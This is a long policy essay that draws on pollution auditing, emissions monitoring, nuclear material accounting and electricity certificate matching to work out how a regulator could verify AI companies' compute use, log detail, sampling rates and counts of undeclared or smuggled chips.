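Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, like American biofuel producers, chose and paid their own auditors. In 2009 the state's pollution regulator let researchers change this arrangement for half of a large group of factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compares what auditors reported under each system with what independent testers found.

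### Auditors that factories could not choose

Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to submit yearly audits since 1996. Auditors visit three times a year, measure the pollution in the factory's air and wastewater, and report to the regulator. No audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile mill, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about $800. For $480, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

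The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues picked about half at random and changed four things about their audits. They assigned the auditors at random and paid each one a fixed $900 from a central pool, enough to do the work properly. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' earned $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

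Near the end of the second year, the colleges also tested factories that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported 7% of factories as over the limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors put 73% of factories just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. Under the new system, that share fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more violations at the factories that couldn't choose them, so better auditors can't explain the whole improvement.

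Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, they averaged 0.21 standard deviations less pollution than the other factories. The worst polluters accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its responses to readings over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% when they were less than 50% over. Honest reports therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a factory expected a serious penalty.

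The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the factories received them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Auditors could have taken the higher fee and measured nothing if there had been no repeat tests, and factories would still have looked for a lenient auditor without random assignment. About 30% of factories submitted no audit, with or without the reform.

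A compute regulator could copy the package by charging operators a levy per chip, using the money to hire auditors, and assigning them at random. The auditors would probably need to stay for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial auditors, because it takes time to learn how a large AI company's systems work. A bigger obstacle is the shortage of auditors to assign. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, far more than the number of organisations that now evaluate AI companies.

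Repeat tests would also have to work differently. A factory tested ten days after an audit is usually still making the same product and waste, but an AI job may have finished by then. The second auditor would have to examine saved logs or re-run the job from records the operator had committed to in advance.

### Meters that cost their owners money when they fail

American power plants measure their sulphur dioxide emissions every hour. Under the Acid Rain Program, which dates from 1990, a plant needs one allowance for each ton it emits, so every ton missing from its report saves it money. The plants install and maintain the monitors themselves, but the regulator decides how they must test them and what happens when a monitor fails.

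Instruments in the chimney measure the concentration of sulphur dioxide and the flow of gas, which together give the mass emitted. The EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009) describes how these instruments are checked. Every day the plant feeds the monitor gases of known concentration, and the error must be no more than 5% of a fixed value near the top of the monitor's scale. Every quarter the plant repeats the test at three concentrations. Once or twice a year, testers measure the chimney gas by a separate method and compare the results. If the results agree to within 7.5%, the plant needs only one such test a year, which rewards good maintenance. Software also compares the gas flow with the plant's output, since a large change in one without the other suggests a faulty flow meter.

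The plant must report a figure for every hour it runs. When it has no valid reading, it must report a substitute figure, which becomes less favourable to the plant as the monitor's record gets worse.

| Monitor's record | Sulphur dioxide figure for a missing hour |
|---|---|
| Valid data for at least 95% of operating hours, and a gap of no more than a day | Average of the hours before and after the gap |
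| Valid data for 80% to 90% of hours | Highest reading in the last 720 valid hours |
| Valid data for less than 80% of hours | Highest concentration the plant could produce |

Suppose a plant normally emits gas with 400 parts per million of sulphur dioxide but could reach 1,500. If its monitor works only 75% of the time, every missing hour counts as 1,500, and in those hours the plant uses up allowances almost four times as fast as it would with a working monitor. Over the whole period, it needs about 70% more allowances. Under the first row of the table alone, a plant could switch off its scrubber (the equipment that removes sulphur dioxide) during a short gap and report the average of the cleaner hours on either side. To prevent this, a plant with a scrubber must use other instruments to show that the scrubber was working, or report the maximum.

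EPA (2021) found that 99.4% of hourly data from 2015 to 2019 came from valid measurements and 0.6% from substitute values. Plants evidently keep their monitors running. The figure doesn't show how often monitors would have failed without the penalty, or whether the readings were accurate. To check accuracy, the EPA relies on software that screens every quarterly report and on state inspectors, some of whom run their own tests. Other American emissions markets have since adopted the same rules, according to the EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025).

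A similar rule for compute would be a manageable burden for an honest operator. If meters failed for 0.6% of the 72 million chip-hours in the running example, 432,000 chip-hours would have no reading. Counting these as restricted research would use up 12% of the operator's allowance of 3.6 million chip-hours. At a 5% failure rate, the missing hours would use up the whole allowance.

The least favourable assumption depends on what the regulator limits. Under a FLOP threshold, the regulator assumes that the chips ran at peak speed, and under a cap on research, it assumes that they did only research. In both cases, it needs separate evidence that the chips were on. A regulator can tell that a power plant is running because the plant delivers electricity to the grid, but a data centre has no such visible product.

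### Chinese monitors and a satellite

Chinese power plants also have monitors in their chimneys, and from the end of 2013 more than 14,000 firms had to publish hourly readings online. In July 2014 the limit on sulphur dioxide for existing coal plants fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most regions, and to 50 in polluted, populous "key regions". *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the monitors' readings with those from a NASA satellite, which the plants could not alter.

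The satellite picks up sulphur dioxide from every source in an area, so Karplus and colleagues used 35 plants that had few other power plants nearby. In the ordinary regions, the monitors showed a fall of 32.5% after the deadline and the satellite a fall of 20.8%. Among the most isolated of these plants, the two almost matched, at 26.8% and 27.0%. In the key regions the monitors showed a fall of 51%, but the satellite showed none. (These figures are on a logarithmic scale, so 51% means a fall of about 40%.)

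Karplus and colleagues found that neighbouring power plants, winter heating and other factories could not explain the difference. Plants might have falsified or left out readings, or moved production to boilers without monitors. In the key regions, plants also tended to report much better compliance after a gap in their data, and these gaps lasted 19 days on average. An American plant would have had to fill such a gap with unfavourable figures.

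The evidence of cheating is suggestive but not conclusive. The comparison in the key regions uses only 190 monthly observations. Allowing for statistical error, the fall in the monitor readings could have been as small as 4%, and the satellite data are consistent with a fall of up to 19%. About half of the monitor readings in the key regions were above the new limit, which means many plants were reporting their own violations.

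Chinese plants had a clear motive to falsify their data, because the penalties for doing so had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit. If an AI company faces a $10 million fine for exceeding a research cap and has a one in five chance of being caught if it hides the excess, hiding it is cheaper on average unless the total fine when caught exceeds $50 million. A compute law would therefore need much heavier penalties for false reports than for honest reports of a violation. It would also have to cover every chip, including old ones without meters, or operators could move work to those chips, as the Chinese plants may have done with their boilers.

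### How inspectors account for plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Operators keep accounts of their material, much as a bank does of its cash, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. For each plant or section of a plant,

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

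In an invented example, a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 780 kg, so 520 kg should remain. Measurement finds 517 kg. Theft could explain the missing 3 kg, but so could plutonium stuck to pipes or the error present in every scale and chemical test.

Inspectors therefore compare the difference with σ, the standard deviation of all the measurement errors combined. If they raise an alarm above 1.64σ, random errors will cause a false alarm only 5% of the time. To catch a real loss 95% of the time, the loss must exceed the alarm level by another 1.64σ. So the

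smallest loss they can reliably detect ≈ 3.3σ.

If σ is 2 kg at this plant, the alarm level is 3.3 kg, so the missing 3 kg would not trigger an alarm. The smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect would be 6.6 kg.

Whether that is good enough depends on the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make a bomb. The IAEA puts it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency also sets a time limit for detection, based on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon. It aims to detect diversion of separated plutonium within a month and of plutonium in spent fuel within three months.

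Large plants are much harder to check. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with an overall error of 1%, σ is 80 kg, and the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is about 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities. The IAEA therefore doesn't rely on the annual accounts alone. Inspectors balance the books more often, install cameras, and take their own samples. They also seal containers they have already measured. If a seal is intact at the next visit, the earlier measurement still stands.

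The IAEA limits its conclusions to what it could check. Hiroshima for Peace reports that, for one year in the early 2020s, the agency concluded that all nuclear material in 72 countries remained in peaceful use. It vouched only for declared material in another 60 countries, where it was still evaluating whether there was undeclared material, and in 45 that had not accepted its wider inspection powers. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency's conclusion for India, Israel and Pakistan covered only the items under safeguards. A compute verifier could likewise certify an operator's declared chips without claiming that there are no others.

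### Where the comparison with compute holds and fails

Nuclear accounting methods suit the chips themselves, because chips are solid objects with serial numbers. Inspectors can count them, seal those in storage and check a random sample of the rest. If an operator altered the meters on 5,000 of its 100,000 chips, it could hide 3.6 million chip-hours of research in a month. Inspectors who examined 60 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered meter, provided they could always recognise one.

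The same error calculation applies to chip-hours. To have a 95% chance of detecting 3.6 million hidden chip-hours, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the verifier would need a σ of at most about 1.1 million, or 1.5% of the month's total. The calculation assumes that errors are random, so it does not hold if the operator can bias the measurements in its own favour.

Limits on how long detection can take also apply to compute. At 40% utilisation, 5,000 hidden chips would take about 58 days to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so a monthly check could catch them in time. All 100,000 chips could reach it in under three days, so a monthly check could come too late.

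The comparison with nuclear material fails for compute that has already been used. Inspectors who doubt a plutonium account can weigh the material again, but used compute leaves nothing to weigh. A month later, an hour of secret training can look the same as an hour of idleness. Training leaves a model behind, but the file can fit on a single drive, and its size doesn't show how much compute went into it. Sulphur dioxide monitoring at power plants is a closer model for measuring use than nuclear accounting, since the plants need hourly readings because the gas also disappears once it leaves the chimney.

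Compute also has no natural significant quantity, because better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, while the physics of a bomb changes little. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, points out that even in nuclear arms control the acceptable uncertainty was a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The article compares missile silos, which are easy to see and have one purpose, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large AI cluster is easy to see, like a silo, but has many uses, like a fermenter.

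### What a compute regime could copy now

The Gujarat reforms need no new technology. A government could assign auditors at random, pay them from a levy, have other auditors repeat some of their work, and reward accuracy. It could also punish false reports more heavily than honest admissions, register and seal chips, and state which sites each conclusion covers. The Gujarat results are the best reason to start with the auditing reforms, although they come from a two-year trial among factories whose pollution was easy to measure again.

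The American system for power plants would be harder to copy because it depends on instruments that compute lacks. AI chips have no usage meter that is secure against their owner. A verifier can test a training detector by running a known training job, but there is no equivalent of the test gas for checking whether a meter can identify a job's purpose, such as distinguishing safety research from capabilities research. Compute also lacks a check as independent as the satellite on how much work the chips did, since a site's electricity use sets only a loose limit on its FLOP. A regulator could already require unfavourable figures in place of missing data, but until chips have secure meters, the rule would mostly apply to gaps in job logs, which the operator writes itself.

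## How detailed the records must be

An operator that writes its own job logs can leave out anything embarrassing unless a regulator specifies what each record must contain. A record's level of detail depends on the time interval it covers, the unit it describes (a site, a chip or a job), the quantity it gives (FLOP, chip-hours or energy) and the purpose it states.

The length of the reporting interval determines whether a burst of work shows up. Suppose a rule caps restricted research at 5% of compute, and the operator in the running example reports once a year. It could use up its allowance of 43.2 million chip-hours by running all 100,000 chips on restricted research for 18 days. At 40% utilisation that is 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the annual report would still show compliance. A monthly cap would limit the operator to a day and a half of such work each month. Hourly records can also expose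 double counting. An operator with 4 million idle chip-hours in a month could report 4 million chip-hours of work twice without its total exceeding the 72 million available. In hourly records, the claims would add up to more than 100,000 chips whenever the double-booked jobs ran at a busy time.

The unit of record matters because a site total can't show whether 10,000 chips worked on one model or on fifty. Records for each chip let a verifier match serial numbers against the chipmaker's sales and find chips that are missing or that appear at two sites. If each job has a record that names the model, the verifier can find a large run that the operator entered as many small ones.

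Chip-hour records can reveal missing time but not how hard the chips worked. A FLOP count can reveal understated utilisation, but honest engineers count FLOP in different ways. Energy readings can come from a meter the operator doesn't control, but they set only a loose limit on how much computation the chips did.

When a company may have relabelled research as customer service, the stated purpose is the entry to test. Extra detail elsewhere doesn't make up for a false purpose, because a company can log a reading for every chip in every second and still label a training run as customer service.

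### How small the unexplained share must be

If the verifier can't explain 5% of the month's 72 million chip-hours, the unexplained 3.6 million chip-hours could supply 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the chips' peak speed, or about 5 × 10²⁴ at 40% utilisation. The first figure is above the European threshold for systemic risk, and the second is about half of it.

European guidelines also contain lower limits. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a model that generates language, images or video generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP, roughly what a model with a billion parameters needs. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes responsible for it when the modification takes more than a third of the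 original training compute.

The table shows what share of the month's chip-hours would be enough to reach each limit.

| Limit | FLOP | Share needed at peak speed | Share needed at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model in the EU | 10²³ | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Modification of a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| Presumed systemic risk in the EU | 10²⁵ | 3.9% | 9.6% |
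| Former US reporting threshold | 10²⁶ | 39% | 96% |

Fairly rough records would have been enough to rule out a hidden run above the American threshold within one month. To rule out one above the European systemic-risk threshold, a verifier that allowed for chips running at peak speed would have had to account for more than 96% of the chip-hours. No realistic records could rule out a hidden run of 10²³ FLOP at an operator of this size.

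Residuals also accumulate. If the same 5% were unexplained every month and all of it went to one hidden run at 40% utilisation, the run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in just under two months. A verifier therefore has to carry each month's residual forward.

The guidelines allow much larger errors in companies' reported figures. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* says that a company may estimate training compute from its hardware or from the model's architecture, as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30% and the company documents its method. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* describes the margin as 30% of the reported estimate. On that reading, a company could report 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run that took 10²⁵ and still meet the standard.

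In the running example, the operator declared 20 million chip-hours of training, or 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. A 30% error in that figure is 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the 5% residual at the same utilisation. If a verifier subtracted estimates with errors this large from a measured total, the remainder would mean very little. The 30% margin is reasonable for its purpose of deciding whether a model is near a threshold. Chip-hours are better for compute accounting because they depend on start times, end times and a chip count, which leave much less to estimate.

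### How many records to check

A verifier can't examine every record, but it can learn a lot from a random sample. If a share p of the records is false, each check has a 1 − p chance of landing on a true one. After n checks,

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

About 300 checks give a 95% chance of catching an operator that falsified 1% of its records, and about 3,000 give the same chance if it falsified 0.1%. These numbers hardly depend on how many records the operator has.

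The verifier is more likely to catch a large false job if it samples chip-hours rather than jobs, because a job's chance of being picked then rises with the chip-hours it used. Suppose the operator ran 50,000 jobs in the month, and a single false one took 720,000 chip-hours, or 1% of the total. If the verifier picked 300 jobs at random, it would have a 0.6% chance of picking that one. If it picked 300 chip-hours at random and looked up the job behind each, the chance would be 95%.

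The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every false record they check. That may be true of a wrong chip count, but it probably isn't true of research labelled as customer service. If auditors recognised only half of the false entries, they would need about 600 checks to catch false entries that made up 1% of the total.

Shavit worked out a version for inspecting chips that save fingerprints of a model's weights at random times. An inspected chip gives the run away only if it took part and also happened to save a fingerprint, so

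chance per inspected chip = share of chips in the run × (1 − e^(−fT)),

where f is the average number of fingerprints per day and T is the number of days between the checks. With one fingerprint every ten days and monthly checks, the second factor is 95%. A run of about 10²⁵ FLOP in a month would occupy roughly 3,800 chips at peak speed, or 3.8% of an operator's 100,000. Each inspection then has a 3.6% chance of finding evidence, and Shavit calculates that 771 inspections a year would catch such a run with 90% probability. A run the size of GPT-3's, about 30 times smaller, would take 24,300 inspections a year. One of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 60.

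Shavit's figures apply to a run that uses twice the legal compute limit, because a fingerprint from before the run passed the limit does not prove a violation. The operator might have stopped in time. To catch violations earlier, a regulator would have to set its detection threshold below the legal limit and pay for more inspections.

### Why the operator must not know what will be checked

All these calculations fail if the operator can predict the sample. Many American air-quality monitors take a reading only once every six days, on a schedule the EPA publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), Eric Zou used satellite data to compare the air around these monitors on monitored and unmonitored days. The air was significantly dirtier on unmonitored days. Most of the difference came from short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when a city was at risk of breaking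 the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the cuts.

An operator could hide restricted research from its auditors without falsifying any of the records they examine. If it knew that they always checked the first week of each month, it could do the research in the other weeks.

As with re-runs, the operator has to send the verifier a hash of its records before the draw, so that the operator can't write suitable entries afterwards. The verifier should then demand the supporting evidence quickly, to leave little time for inventing bills and customer requests. Neither party should control the draw alone. Each can choose a secret random number, and both commit to their numbers before either reveals one. They then combine the two numbers, and the result is random as long as at least one party was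 honest.

### What the dispute over hourly electricity shows

Companies that claim to run on renewable power have argued for years about the time intervals over which to match their electricity certificates to their consumption. Most of them follow the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, a set of rules for corporate emissions accounts. Its 2015 guidance asks them to match the two "as close as possible" in time, and companies commonly match annual totals.

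An invented data centre shows how much this can hide. It draws 100 megawatts day and night, or 2,400 megawatt-hours a day, and buys certificates from a solar farm that produces 300 megawatts for eight hours, also 2,400 megawatt-hours. Over a day or a year the totals agree, and the company claims 100% renewable power. The hourly figure is

matched share = sum of the smaller of generation and consumption in each hour ÷ total consumption.

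The farm covers all 100 megawatts in the eight sunny hours and none in the other sixteen. The matched share is 800 of 2,400 megawatt-hours, or 33%, even though every certificate is genuine.

Models of electricity grids suggest that the interval also affects what companies build. In *System-level impacts of voluntary carbon-free electricity procurement strategies* (2024), Xu, Ricks and colleagues at Princeton found that annual matching did little to reduce long-run emissions, largely because buyers paid for cheap wind and solar farms that developers would have built anyway. Hourly matching reduced emissions more but cost more, because buyers also had to pay for storage or clean plants that can run at night. Riepin and Brown at TU Berlin found that matching the last few per cent of hours accounted for much of the extra cost. Few companies have matched hourly for long enough to test these model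 results.

In October 2025, the GHG Protocol proposed making hourly matching compulsory for large companies while letting those below a size threshold continue with annual matching. Its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) reports that, of the 909 respondents who rated the idea, 22% supported it and 70% gave it little or no support. Among companies, 12% supported it and 82% gave it little or no support. Academics and campaign groups were almost evenly divided. Data and software firms, which might sell the tools, were 81% in favour, but none of the six firms that verify emissions reports supported the proposal. Among opponents, 87% feared that it would discourage companies from buying clean power at all, 86% objected to the cost and administration, and 71% doubted that it would make the accounts meaningfully more accurate.

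Large technology companies disagree with many other companies about matching by time and place. pv magazine's *Keeping the GHG Protocol an engine of corporate PPA growth* (2026) describes Google as a staunch advocate of it. The energy company Schneider Electric opposes making it compulsory. Mike Nolan, one of its directors, said hourly tracking was possible only in certain regions, and that most of the companies it advises lack the analysts and software that big technology firms have. Many companies told the FRC, Britain's accounting regulator, that hourly matching could be the most burdensome part of the proposals.

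In July 2026 the GHG Protocol's board asked its experts to work on several reporting approaches instead of settling on one, according to the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). Trellis' *Update GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* reported that the working group would reconvene in September to address more than 1,100 comments. The revision is now part of a joint standard with the International Organization for Standardization. Mondaq's *GHG Protocol Announces ISO Partnership To Develop Unified Carbon Accounting Standards* gives the second quarter of 2027 for the next consultation and the end of 2028 for publication. The Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate goals, has moved faster. It will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to Wright (2026)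 in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*.

The objections are weaker for compute. The scheduling software in a large cluster already records when each job starts and stops, whereas utilities in many countries don't supply hourly data and many registries can't issue hourly certificates. Few operators would have to report, and they have the kind of staff that Schneider Electric's clients worry about lacking. An AI job also runs on particular chips at particular times, so hourly records of it don't add the false precision that some critics see in the electricity proposal, where nobody can trace power through a grid from one plant to one customer. And if the law requires compute reports, operators can't avoid the burden by dropping out, as buyers of voluntary certificates can.

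The electricity proposal would let a company without hourly data use a standard "load profile", an estimate of how consumption usually varies over the day. Copying this in compute reports would be dangerous, because the estimate would hide the bursts that hourly records are meant to reveal.

### What each check needs

The most detailed record isn't always the most useful one, because checks differ in which kind of detail they depend on.

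| Purpose of the check | Time interval | Unit | Quantity and other entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging a price or tax on compute | Month | Operator | Chip-hours or FLOP |
| Enforcing a cap on research | Month | Job | Chip-hours and purpose |
| Enforcing prompt notice of a run above 10²⁵ FLOP | Day | Job | FLOP and the model served |
| Finding overlapping claims | Hour | Chip | Chip-hours and job number |
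| Recognising training from the chips' own readings | Second | Chip | Power, memory use and similar readings |
| Spotting training from outside the building | Half a second or less | Site | Power |

Unless some uses are exempt, misreporting a job's purpose doesn't change the tax owed, so a tax authority can ignore most of what a job log contains. Enforcing a research cap requires a purpose for every job, but monthly totals are enough. Enforcing prompt notice requires more frequent reports. European rules give a company two weeks to notify the authorities once a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and the operator in the example could perform almost five times that much computation in that time. As with nuclear inspections, the reporting interval has to depend on how quickly the operator could break the rule.

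The site meter needs the shortest interval between readings because it is used to detect a rhythm of about one cycle per second. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, reducing the readings from two a second to one cut the detection rate from nearly 100% to 33%. A standard electricity meter that reports every half hour would be far too slow.

### How much data this produces

The nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses would take 36 bytes at four bytes each. Adding the time and the chip's identity brings a record to about 50 bytes. If each of the 100,000 chips produces one record a second,

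100,000 chips × 86,400 seconds × 50 bytes ≈ 430 GB a day,

or about 158 terabytes a year. One record per chip per hour would take only 120 MB a day. A single site meter that produced a 50-byte record twice a second would fill less than 9 MB a day, even though it has the shortest interval in the table, because it covers all the chips at once.

Even the largest of these logs is small for an AI company. One day of it takes up about half as much space as one saved copy of a 405-billion-parameter model. If storage cost $25 per terabyte per month, keeping a full year of logs would cost about $4,000 a month, compared with $144 million for the month's computing at $2 per chip-hour.

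The number of chip-hours auditors can check is a much tighter constraint than the size of the logs, because few people evaluate AI companies. If an auditor needed two hours to check one sampled chip-hour against bills and code, 300 checks a month would take about four auditors, and 3,000 would take about 38.

### Keeping fine records and showing coarse ones

Operators have good reasons to prefer coarse records. Detailed logs can reveal how a company builds its models, and every extra entry could contain an honest mistake. Automatic analysis also produces false alarms. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate in classifying jobs may be too high if each error could lead to a report to a regulator.

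Anyone can compute monthly totals from per-second records, but not the reverse. If the operator kept only monthly totals, a verifier that becomes suspicious in June can't find out what the chips did on a particular day in March.

The operators mainly object to other people seeing and analysing the detail, and storing it is cheap. A regulator could therefore require detailed records but limit who can open them, using three tiers of access.

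The registry would publish a monthly summary listing the number and type of chips at each site, the total chip-hours, the chip-hours in each category of use, and the residual. Outsiders could use it to compare operators and follow trends, and a tax authority would need little else.

The operator would keep job records under seal. Each day it would send the verifier a hash of that day's records, and each month auditors would open the records behind about 300 randomly drawn chip-hours. Larger jobs are more likely to be drawn, so the company's biggest training run would almost certainly be included every month. The public most wants that job checked, but it is also the one the company most wants to keep secret, so the auditors would probably have to read its record in a secure room on the company's premises.

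The second-by-second logs would stay on site, also hashed, and the verifier could open them only on a challenge. Grounds for a challenge might include a false job record, a residual above 3.9%, a mismatch with an outside meter or a credible complaint from an employee. The challenge would cover only the disputed chips and hours. The operator would have to open about 300 GB of logs to settle a dispute like the one in the invented cloud example, which involved 8,500 chips over 200 hours. Heim and colleagues suggest a similar gradation for cloud providers, with spot checks for less risky activities, continuous monitoring for riskier ones and exemptions for small customers.

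An operator with something to hide might delete its logs and blame a fault. Counting missing hours as restricted research would discourage this, but the regulator would also have to set a minimum time for keeping logs. A year would be sensible, since a hidden run that used only 1% of the chip-hours would take almost ten months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation.

The verifier should also open a few raw logs at random, even when nothing looks wrong. If it challenged only bad job records, an operator that kept plausible ones could expect nobody to read the logs beneath them. A matching hash shows only that the operator hasn't changed a log since sending the hash. To detect a log that was false from the start, the verifier needs something from outside to compare it with, such as a cloud provider's bill or readings from a meter on the power cable.

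## Whether hidden computing can be ruled out

A cloud provider's bill or a meter on a power cable can expose a false log only if the verifier knows that the chips exist. Finding undeclared chips is a separate task, which Baker and colleagues say includes finding both hidden data centres and large collections of chips scattered among many places.

Those who think hidden computing can be ruled out point to the size of frontier AI. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs billions of dollars, draws more than 100 megawatts and needs a large staff, and Lifland considers large training runs the hardest kind of research to hide. Pessimists worry about smuggled chips, older chips missing from current records, and small sites that add up to a large one. Both sides could be right about different amounts of compute, so a verifier needs to know how big a hidden cluster could get before anyone noticed.

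### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart would mainly track chips instead of searching for secret buildings. They expect covert data centres to be hard to detect, and point out that only a few companies make advanced chips. Inspectors would first locate the existing chips, using self-reports and visits, or start the count at the factories. After that, cameras would check that declared chips stayed where they were, and a registry would follow the rest by serial number through each sale, resale and disposal. The sum is similar to the one for plutonium:

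missing chips = chips sold into the country − chips resold abroad − chips scrapped − chips located.

The figures below are invented, for a country that has bought two million chips in three years. Each error is one standard deviation.

| Entry | Chips | Error | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold into the country | 2,000,000 | 2,000 | Warranty replacements entered twice |
| Resold abroad | 150,000 | 7,500 | Foreign buyers who never confirm delivery |
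| Scrapped | 100,000 | 10,000 | Broken chips thrown away without a record |
| Located by inspectors | 1,735,000 | 5,200 | Miscounts, and sites checked only by sample |

That leaves 15,000 chips missing. If the errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 13,700 chips. With the 5% false-alarm rate used for plutonium, inspectors would raise an alarm only if more than about 22,500 chips were missing, so they would attribute the missing 15,000 to record-keeping errors. The smallest hidden cluster they could reliably detect is 3.3 times the combined error, or about 45,000 chips. At a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each and 40% utilisation, those chips could reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in less than a week.

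Better records and inspections would make much smaller clusters noticeable. If owners had to hand in every scrapped chip, the smallest noticeable cluster would fall to about 31,000 chips. If foreign buyers also had to confirm every resale, it would fall to 18,000, and if inspectors then checked every chip individually, to 6,600. But a cluster of 6,600 chips could still exceed the European threshold in 44 days.

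A registry of serial numbers can do better than these totals suggest because it identifies particular missing chips and their last known owners. If 15,000 missing chips had belonged to thousands of different owners, the cause would probably be careless records. If one company had bought them all, inspectors would know whom to visit. However, the calculation assumes honest mistakes, which partly cancel out, whereas a smuggler's false entries would all reduce the number of chips recorded as missing.

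Some chips never enter such a registry. Older ones may have changed hands several times before it opened, and about 32,000 of Nvidia's A100s match the peak speed of 10,000 of the chips in the example. Chinese production is a bigger gap. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. A 10% error in an outsider's estimate of that figure would be 57,000 chips, more than the smallest noticeable cluster in the example. A more accurate count would need China's cooperation.

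### Looking for undeclared sites

There seems to be no published estimate of the smallest data centre outsiders could find, but power use gives a rough idea. At 1 kilowatt per chip, plus a fifth more for cooling, 100,000 chips draw 120 megawatts. A site that large needs its own substation and a lot of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. A site with 5,000 chips draws about 6 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories.

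A regulator can ask electricity companies in its own country for a list of large customers and visit any whose electricity use it can't explain. It can't do that abroad, and a satellite image of a building doesn't show what the machines inside are computing. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and other open sources only as supplements to stronger methods.

People who work at a hidden site may be a better source. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because the result depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A large secret project is probably more likely to be exposed than a small one. For example, if each person has a 1% chance of reporting the site within a year, and they decide independently, a site known to 200 people has an 87% chance of exposure in that year, and one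 known to 20 people has an 18% chance. Colleagues who share a motive or a fear don't decide independently, so the true chance could be much lower.

Intelligence agencies may also find sites, but outsiders can rarely check their claims. In February 2026 a senior American official said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which require a US licence for export to China. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official said the chips were at a data centre in Inner Mongolia but would not say how the government knew. Such a claim might be enough for a government to open an inquiry, but another country would have no reason to accept it as proof.

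### What is known about smuggled chips

The reports on DeepSeek describe a failed inspection. Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a claim by unnamed sources that the chips first went to data centres in countries where Nvidia could legally sell them, and that the equipment was dismantled and shipped to China after the sites had passed inspection. Nvidia called such reports far-fetched, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*, which put the alleged number of chips at "several thousand". If the sources are right, the inspectors may have counted correctly on the day they came, which is a good argument for cameras and repeat visits.

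Estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China are rough. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* cites an Epoch AI finding that trade figures were consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025. At an assumed $30,000 to $70,000 per chip, $3 billion would buy 43,000 to 100,000 chips. UA.News' *Study finds Blackwell traces in Chinese AI models* repeats another Epoch AI figure from TechCrunch, that about two million advanced chips reached China covertly in 2024 and 2025. Neither account makes clear what that figure includes. At $30,000 each, two million chips would have cost $60 billion, twenty times the estimate for the Malaysian route, so the figure deserves little weight without Epoch AI's own explanation.

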